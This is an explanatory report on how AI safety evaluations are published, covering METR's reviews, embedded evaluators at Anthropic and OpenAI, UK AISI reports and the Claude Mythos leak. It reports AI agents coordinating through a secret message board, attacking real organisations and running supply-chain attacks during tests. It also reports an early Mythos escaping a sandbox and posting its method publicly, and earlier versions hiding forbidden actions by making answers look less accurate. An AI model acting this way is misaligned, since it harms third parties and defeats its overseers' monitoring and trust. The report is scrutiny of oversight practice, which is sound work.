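METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 83 days after Anthropic published its report and almost four months after the mid-July date the report described. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For a compulsory review, Anthropic would ask the reviewer to publish within 30 days of receiving the report.

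METR made up for some of the delay by publishing a more current study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff involved thought it likely that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. When METR earlier reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the public version left out only five passages from the version METR saw.

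Anthropic's reason for these redactions is credible. Instructions for faster AI research would be valuable to rivals, and spreading them could increase the risk METR was assessing. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in those instructions, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive counted. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting Anthropic's alone.

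### How the public learned of the July 2026 breakouts

The public first learned of the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's similar breakouts from company announcements, not periodic reports. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI disclosed that its agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked together through a secret message board. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had requested the outside analysis but limited it to 7–13 July, when many of the key events leading up to the attack took place. Both documents came out about six weeks after that period.

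Six weeks is quick compared with the state laws' annual summaries, and the outside analysis was more than twice as long as OpenAI's. A weakness is that it covered only one week. METR and Redwood could check OpenAI's account of that week, but not whether the warning signs had begun earlier or how well OpenAI responded afterwards.

The attack also strengthened the case for letting reviewers in earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Reviewers would need to see how a company trains, uses and monitors its models, which means working inside it.

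### Reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Two unnamed people leaked to Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Another source said that information a company considers a trade secret can also be needed to judge a model's risk, as METR's November assessment soon illustrated.

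Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's staff had started work there. Six of them have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

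OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes work by four organisations. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor training. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

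Three of the agreements differ in ways that matter to readers:

| Reviewer | What the company can remove | What the reviewer can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Sensitive details, through narrow redactions | Disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Explain publicly how the redactions affect its conclusions |
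| Transluce at OpenAI | Trade secrets and other non-public information; Transluce also can't publish results on internal-only models | Appeal to executives and a board committee; disclose restrictions that affected its conclusions |

Suppose Osprey is still internal and a reviewer finds that it often lies to its testers. At Anthropic, METR could publish that conclusion, though perhaps without the supporting numbers. At OpenAI, the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* would prevent Transluce from publishing it, even though outsiders already know least about internal models. Transluce would instead give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could press the company to act.

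Even a small redaction can remove useful evidence. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI asked METR to delete a reference to differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, because it considers drafts confidential. The deletion didn't change METR's conclusions, but readers lost some of the evidence about how OpenAI had responded to one of METR's recommendations.

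According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly give companies time to repair a flaw before disclosing it, because attackers could use it. That reason hardly applies if the finding is that a company's tests are poor, since attackers gain little from knowing that and a delay mostly protects the company's reputation.

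*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which also restrict its conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing office rumours, and Apollo can say publicly if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But if an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious worry may well decide to keep quiet, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that involved contact with METR.

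Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's, so Altman's promise of employee-like access remains unmet for at least one of the four.

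The four also differ in how independent they are. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The public has less reason to treat Goodfire as an auditor, though it may still make OpenAI's models safer.

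The time given to outside reviewers has increased more clearly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, whereas outside testers used to get a week or two. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so its report can't be complete before mid-January. Transluce and OpenAI then plan to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

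## The UK AI Security Institute's publication practice

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce publish on terms they agreed with the companies they review. AISI is part of the UK government, but it also can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. The government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. For its first two years, AISI shared results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2026 it published more about individual models.

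### What AISI publishes and withholds

In an early policy statement, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results and would restrict proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to answer or fail them, making the score nearly meaningless.

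Much of what AISI publishes isn't about any particular model. Its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes free testing software and research papers on topics such as how chatbots persuade people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect, AISI's program for running evaluations. Outsiders can therefore build tests like AISI's, though they can't rerun the confidential ones.

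AISI hasn't always named the models it tests. When it published its first results in May 2024, it called five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether these were the companies' latest versions. Later that year AISI named Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it had tested jointly with its American counterpart. Going by the titles and summaries on AISI's list, it published one evaluation of named models in 2025 and five between April and September 2026, including those of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

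The 2024 policy contains no rule on whether a developer may read a report before publication, ask for changes or block it. A developer could object to a report by citing the restriction on proprietary information, but the policy doesn't specify who decides if AISI disagrees. METR's terms with Anthropic are clearer on this point.

### Two years of tests in one report

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pools results from more than 30 frontier systems. The report covers hacking, chemistry and biology, the ability to work without supervision, safeguards, and skills a model would need to escape human control. The UK government wanted the report to "cut through hype", according to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI wrote that it aimed to show broad trends, not to "benchmark or compare specific models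 or developers".

| Test | Earlier result | Result by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at an apprentice's level | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks, such as buying computing power | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts, 2022 | 60% above them |
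| Expert time needed to jailbreak a leading system for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a system released six months later |

The human experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a score 60% higher than theirs is about 61%, well short of perfect. AISI also found that novices using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for producing a virus in a laboratory, compared with novices who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group did, rather than the 94% you would get by multiplying 20% by 4.7.

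The jailbreak results are the clearest example of how readers lose useful information when AISI leaves out names. AISI calls the two systems in the last row Model A and Model B. It found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. Some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. A bank choosing a model would not know which were which. AISI attributed the difference mostly to how much effort companies had made, and a company that has made little effort has less reason to improve if nobody can identify it.

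Pooling can also make progress look more general than it is. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours comes from two systems and one of the kinds of misuse that are best defended against, and AISI wrote that progress had been much more limited elsewhere. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government acknowledged that protection varied between companies but still described "huge strides".

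Many of the report's graphs plot the best score so far, so the line can never fall. Suppose Osprey, the invented model from earlier sections, took over a network in 30% of attempts, and models from three other companies then scored 5%, 10% and 25%. The line would stay at 30%, and readers wouldn't learn that one rival had nearly caught up or that another was far behind.

A yearly summary also goes out of date quickly. AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete half the time was doubling roughly every eight months, or faster, though it warned readers not to treat the summary as a forecast. Doubling every eight months would have taken that length from about an hour in mid-2025 to a little over two hours by April 2026. That month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, its 20-hour simulated attack. The comparison is rough because the model failed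 in most attempts and the attack was a different kind of test, but in May AISI confirmed that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

### What a named result adds

AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, is much narrower but supports more conclusions. AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the two Astra models, and Sol failed every attempt. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra came out about two months apart, so readers can see how quickly the ability appeared.

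Readers can also compare AISI's result, obtained with the safeguards off, with the 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra. Together, the two figures show how much depends on the safeguards, since cost wouldn't deter many attackers. Astra's quickest run used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9. Readers couldn't match an unnamed model's score with a system card.

Naming the models can also mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's or Google's. All three models in this report are OpenAI's, and AISI wrote only that it expects to test other companies' models in future.

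Companies may also mind being named for weak safeguards more than for dangerous capabilities. A high score on a hacking test is worrying, but it also advertises how capable the model is. Weak safeguards are only bad publicity, and AISI's trends report did not name the companies that had them.

### Testing by permission

A developer can influence what AISI publishes without a formal veto, because it can refuse to share its next model. In May 2024, MPs on the Commons science committee were worried about reports that AISI couldn't get access to some models before release. Companies had promised this access at the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier, according to Computer Weekly.

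Governments can also interfere. In September 2026, after AISI had lost access once in June, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. If AISI gets only a week with a model, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an interruption that long could span the model's entire testing period and its launch.

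AISI also works with the companies it tests. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for safeguard testing: to inform governments and to help developers fix weaknesses. A company's engineers will probably be more open with a tester that reports faults privately, but a tester that relies on that openness has a reason to word its public reports gently.

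Some evidence suggests that AISI publishes unwelcome findings anyway. On 28 September, days after news of the White House's request, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on.) OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. This is reassuring only about the findings AISI chose to publish, because outsiders can't count any it dropped or toned down.

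AISI has more freedom with open-weight models because anyone can download them, so developers can't block its evaluations by withholding access. In July 2026 it named two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated that their hacking skills were four to seven months behind those of the leading closed models. AISI may therefore find it easiest to be blunt about companies it doesn't depend on for access.

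### Whether AISI should publish more or approve models

The best argument for AISI's selective openness is that private testing gets faults fixed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. If AISI immediately named every system with weak safeguards, the public would learn more about current models, but attackers would know which ones to use. Companies might also stop cooperating, and the public might then learn nothing about later models.

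This argument doesn't justify permanent anonymity, because naming a model gives attackers little help once the company has fixed the fault or withdrawn the model. By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 systems. The titles and summaries on its list name only five of them, though some of its research papers name others. For each model, AISI could at least publish the version it tested, how long it had, and whether it asked for changes. Such a record might embarrass a company, but an attacker could do very little with it. The science committee had raised the question of requested changes in 2024, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

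Critics also object that AISI doesn't approve or reject models. In its 2024 policy, AISI wrote that its tests are not comprehensive, that it does not aim to designate any system "safe", and that it is not responsible for developers' release decisions. This caution is sensible, because AISI has found a way round every set of safeguards it has tested, and longer test runs often reveal new abilities. A government certificate would imply more than the tests can establish, and companies would quote it in their marketing.

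The main problem is that a company can release a model even when AISI has found something alarming. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ. The committee lists ten gaps in British policy, including no legal right to test models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no powers to stop a release. AISI can't fill these gaps by publishing more, but a public warning would let MPs and customers put pressure on the company.

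### Changes in 2026

AISI became more open about its own mistakes in 2026. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access to mimic a real attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and was ready to resume most work by 1 October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reviewing its test design. Later that month it published an investigation into why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

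The government also released a warning from AISI unusually fast. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on Sunday 29 November, and his office published it the next day. In the Danish newspaper article *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, Fischer-Nielsen (2026) called the letter ominous and reported that a breakthrough had sped up AI development and that the people behind it risked losing control. By contrast, AISI's first trends report included results that were up to two years old. But the prime minister's office chose to publish the letter and could keep the next one private.

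Parliament has had trouble getting answers from AISI directly. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter of 7 September to AISI's director that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request, and had then proposed a date when members were away.

AISI's legal powers did not change. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial answer from April, took the same position. By 23 September, Narayan (2026), now AI minister, had told the committee's chair that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which allows for a law but doesn't promise one.

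A legal right to test models would remove the companies' strongest leverage over AISI, but it would not by itself give the public more information. The EU's AI Office, for example, sees far more than the public does. If MPs want AISI's results to reach the public, they would also need to give it a duty to publish them.

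## The Claude Mythos leak and the official reports that followed

On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. On 7 April, Anthropic published a system card and a risk report on the model, and AISI released its own test results that month. Readers can check most of what Fortune quoted from the draft against these later documents, which is seldom possible with a leak.

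### The exposed files

The files were exposed because the content management system for Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*. Staff apparently forgot to mark some files, and anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve them without logging in. Roy Paz of the security firm LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, separately found and reviewed the material. Pauwels estimated the number of files at close to 3,000.

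Many of the files were leftovers from old blog posts, such as banners and logos. Others were more private, including a PDF about an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The draft announcement had headings and a publication date, which suggests that Anthropic intended to publish something like it.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, quoted the draft, in which Anthropic wrote that it had finished training Mythos and called it "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". The model would belong to a new, more expensive tier named Capybara. Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and wrote that it foreshadowed a wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster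 than defenders could respond. Anthropic planned to give some organisations early access so that they could strengthen their code first.

Anthropic confirmed less than the leaked draft claimed. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was developing a model with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity", that it considered the model a "step change", and that a small group of customers was testing it. The company blamed human error for the leak and described the files as "early drafts of content considered for publication". It did not say how much better the model was at security work than its predecessors, or which of the draft's claims it still stood by.

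Days later, Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that Paz found further signs in the code that the company was preparing to launch Capybara. Fortune's account of this second leak contained no new evidence about how well the model could hack.

### Headlines and share prices

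Some claims changed as other outlets repeated them. Nolan wrote that Anthropic believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks, without putting the phrase in quotation marks. PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, presented "poses unprecedented cybersecurity risks" as a quotation from the draft. The phrase may well come from the draft, but Nolan's article doesn't establish that. Quartz reported a warning that Mythos itself could let attacks grow faster than defenders could counter them, but the passage in Fortune made that prediction about later models.

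Gizmodo's *Leaked Anthropic Model Presents ‘Unprecedented Cybersecurity Risks,’ Much to Pentagon’s Pleasure* called the episode "a pretty good ad for Anthropic" and pointed to a report that the company was considering going public later in the year. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, cited the leak as evidence "that we have a problem here". Michael had a reason to read the leak that way, because the Pentagon was then in court over its attempt to label Anthropic a security risk.

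Shares in cybersecurity companies fell the next day, 27 March. Sharecast News' *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026) recorded the falls partway through trading. Maliarenko and Saifutdinova, citing Bloomberg, reported the day's low points and a 6.1% drop in a fund tracking the sector. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* describes earlier falls on 23 February, just after Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that scans code for flaws. The March falls look less remarkable beside those in February.

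| Company | Fall on 23 February, after the code scanner | Fall by 15:15 GMT on 27 March, after the leak | Lowest point reported on 27 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | About 11% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Zscaler | About 11% | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Palo Alto Networks | About 3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |

Shares in CrowdStrike and Zscaler fell more over an ordinary product than over a model said to endanger the whole internet. Investors were probably worried about the companies' future profits, and it is impossible to tell from a share price alone how much of a fall reflects that worry and how much reflects a judgement about the damage hackers might do.

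Several analysts thought the market had misread even the commercial news. The bank Berenberg called the wider sell-off "harsh" and estimated that tools for writing secure code made up only about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market. Joe Taigai, a fund manager who held some of the shares, asked why the best security companies wouldn't be fighting the threat if it was real. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were doing so. On 7 April Anthropic named both as partners and disclosed that many partners had been using Mythos for several weeks, so the two companies may already have had the model when their shares fell.

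There is less evidence about how the market responded to the official release. *CyberSecurity* (2026), a 9 April post on a forum for investment professionals, describes a "sharp but brief" sell-off, though this may refer partly to March.

### What Anthropic published on 7 April

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) announced that the company would not make the model, now called Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, mainly because of its hacking ability. According to a footnote, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which doesn't cover cyberattacks, did not require this decision.

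Anthropic instead gave access to members of a defensive programme. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws. It monitored their requests for misuse but did not automatically block suspicious ones, because defenders often need to do things that look like attacks.

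The system card's chapter on hacking has three main tests. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of competition puzzles, and Mythos solved each one in all ten attempts. Anthropic now considers this test too easy to be informative. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a description, Mythos succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, previously the company's best model, succeeded on 67%, so the failure rate fell by roughly half.

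In the most realistic of the three tests, Anthropic gave Mythos known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and had it try 250 times to turn them into working attacks. Mythos did far better than earlier models, but nearly all its successes relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs, Mythos still did better. Overall, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so a successful attack in the test would not have been enough to break into a real user's computer.

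Outside testers also tried an early version and found that it could complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic named METR and the research group Epoch AI as testers of the model's research abilities but did not name the testers in the hacking chapter, so readers couldn't judge their independence or look up their methods.

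The accompanying risk report, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), covers the risk that Mythos might itself do harm inside an organisation that uses it, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to an outside server. Anthropic judged this risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The report expressly excludes deliberate misuse, including misuse by hackers, which dominated the headlines in March. Someone who had read about unprecedented risks and then opened the risk report could easily have concluded that Anthropic had changed its mind, but the two documents were about different risks.

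### The draft, claim by claim

Most of the draft's claims held up, although several were too vague to be wrong.

| Claim in the draft | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos is Anthropic's most powerful model so far | The system card calls it the company's most capable to date | Right |
| Training is complete | Staff used several versions before the final one, and Fortune did not report when Anthropic wrote the draft | Unclear |
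| It belongs to a new tier called Capybara | Anthropic launched it as Claude Mythos Preview | Out of date |
| It is expensive to run | After the free credits, partners pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output | Plausible |
| Selected organisations will get early access to secure their code | Over 50 organisations did | Right |
| It is not yet ready for general release | Anthropic did not plan to release this model generally at all | Understated |
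| It scores "dramatically higher" than Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity | 83% against 67% on CyberGym, with a larger gap on Firefox | Right, but the gap depends on the test |
| It is far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities | It was well ahead at exploiting flaws, but perhaps not at finding them | Partly overstated |
| Coming models will exploit flaws much faster than defenders can respond | Similar models came quickly, but so did a large repair effort | Unsettled |

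The most important claim is that Mythos was far ahead of every other model, and AISI's results were the first detailed outside evidence on it. In its April post, AISI reported that Mythos solved 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, Mythos averaged 22 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

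Mythos could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so the failure is weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial systems. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. This finding is serious, but much narrower than the claim in the draft.

AISI's first results probably understated the model that Anthropic's partners had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, distinguishes an early version from the stronger one released on 7 April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version, which AISI retested in May, did better on The Last Ones and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder noted that no model had passed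 Cooling Tower before. With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the Cooling Tower result and Epoch AI's wider comparison also suggest that the newer version was stronger. AISI published the new figures 36 days after the launch.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. The released version was about seven months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The early version of Mythos was roughly level with GPT-5.5, which helps explain why some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They had been looking at scores for a different version, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

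Epoch AI isn't a complete outsider, because it tested Mythos before release and many of the scores it used came from developers. But it also used results from AISI and independent benchmarks, and it published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic.

Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI found it unclear how much that skill had advanced. Its best evidence of a large jump was a surge in reported flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

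But spending also rose. If a company spends ten times as much on searching and finds three times as many flaws, the model doing the searching may not have improved. The startup AISLE claimed that some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a huge program. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program used across the internet, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

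Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more impressed. It considered Mythos as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the clearest gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Both are valuable to a small team that has to check every report by hand.

Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). This is good news for defenders, but it doesn't settle the argument either, because nobody knows how many flaws an older model would have found on the same budget.

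On this point the leaked draft was arguably more accurate than Anthropic's official announcement. The quoted warning was about exploiting flaws, whereas the Glasswing page emphasized the thousands of flaws Mythos had found. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later said that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

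The prediction about defenders is harder to assess. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests, and its launch caused no catastrophe. But in July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so the danger to companies was real. Anthropic's restrictions and its partners' repairs may also have prevented some of the harm Anthropic predicted. Epoch AI thought that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to patch software much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

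### What the leaked draft left out

The leaked document was a draft press release, and the embarrassing material came out later in the official reports.

The system card describes a test in which a simulated user told an earlier version of Mythos to escape from a secured computer and contact the researcher running the test. The model escaped, gained access to the open internet and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. It did not reach Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights.

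In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, earlier versions of the model did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. In one case, the model got an exact answer by a prohibited method and reasoned that its submission shouldn't look too accurate. Anthropic saw no clear cases of this in the final version, but it had already shared earlier versions with some outside users. In the risk report, Anthropic also admits to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it judged tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones.

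None of the passages Fortune quoted mentions these incidents, possibly because the document was an announcement, which has little room for such detail. The final Glasswing announcement leaves them out too. Readers had to find them in the system card, which is more than 240 pages long.

Anthropic also corrected its official documents. The day after publication, it removed an Opus 4.6 quotation that the system card had wrongly attributed to Mythos. Two days later, it changed a passage in the risk report to make clear that staff had tried to defeat only one key component of a monitoring system. The original wording had made the safeguards sound better tested than they were. Both documents list their changes at the front. The leaked draft had no such list, so its readers could only guess what Anthropic would have changed before publishing it.

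Gizmodo saw little reason to think that Anthropic had leaked the files on purpose, and the evidence supports this. A marketing team would be unlikely to plant an image about someone's parental leave, and leaving files unsecured is bad publicity for a company that warns others about security. The Claude Code leak a few days later makes carelessness even more likely. But an accidental leak can still work as advertising. The public saw Anthropic's praise for its own model without the failed tests or the fact that AISI's ranges have no active defenders.

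Some scepticism continued after the official release. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a critic who suspected hype because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and it wasn't clear what role humans had played in finding the flaws. The complaint was reasonable, and even more so in March. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's review have since answered much of it, though only people with access to Mythos can repeat the tests on it.

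### Twelve days' warning

The most useful preparation had begun before the leak. Many Glasswing partners were already using the model, and Anthropic had reported the flaws behind the three examples in its Glasswing announcement early enough for maintainers to fix them by 7 April. One of these flaws had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The passages Fortune quoted from the draft did not identify any specific flaws to patch.

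On 29 March, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also privately warning top US government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. According to Fortune (2026), these warnings had begun at least a month before 10 April, and so well before the leak.

A more visible response came only with the official release. That week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, as RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* reported. Despite the publicity, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American power plants and banks, still couldn't use the model as of 21 April, although some other agencies could, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

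The leak may still have helped a little. A security manager who read Fortune's article could have used it to argue for quicker software updates or a bigger budget. AISI gave similar advice in April, to install updates and control access, and organisations could follow it without knowing exactly what Mythos could do. But a manager would have found it far easier to persuade sceptical bosses with AISI's numbers than with an unpublished advertisement.

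Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. The most capable model discussed in the company's first periodic risk report, dated the same day, was Opus 4.6. Because of the leak, the public learned of Mythos after 30 days instead of 42, but test results still took the full 42 days to appear. California's SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to publish anything sooner, since the law doesn't count access for outside testers as a release and Anthropic described its early customers as testing the model.

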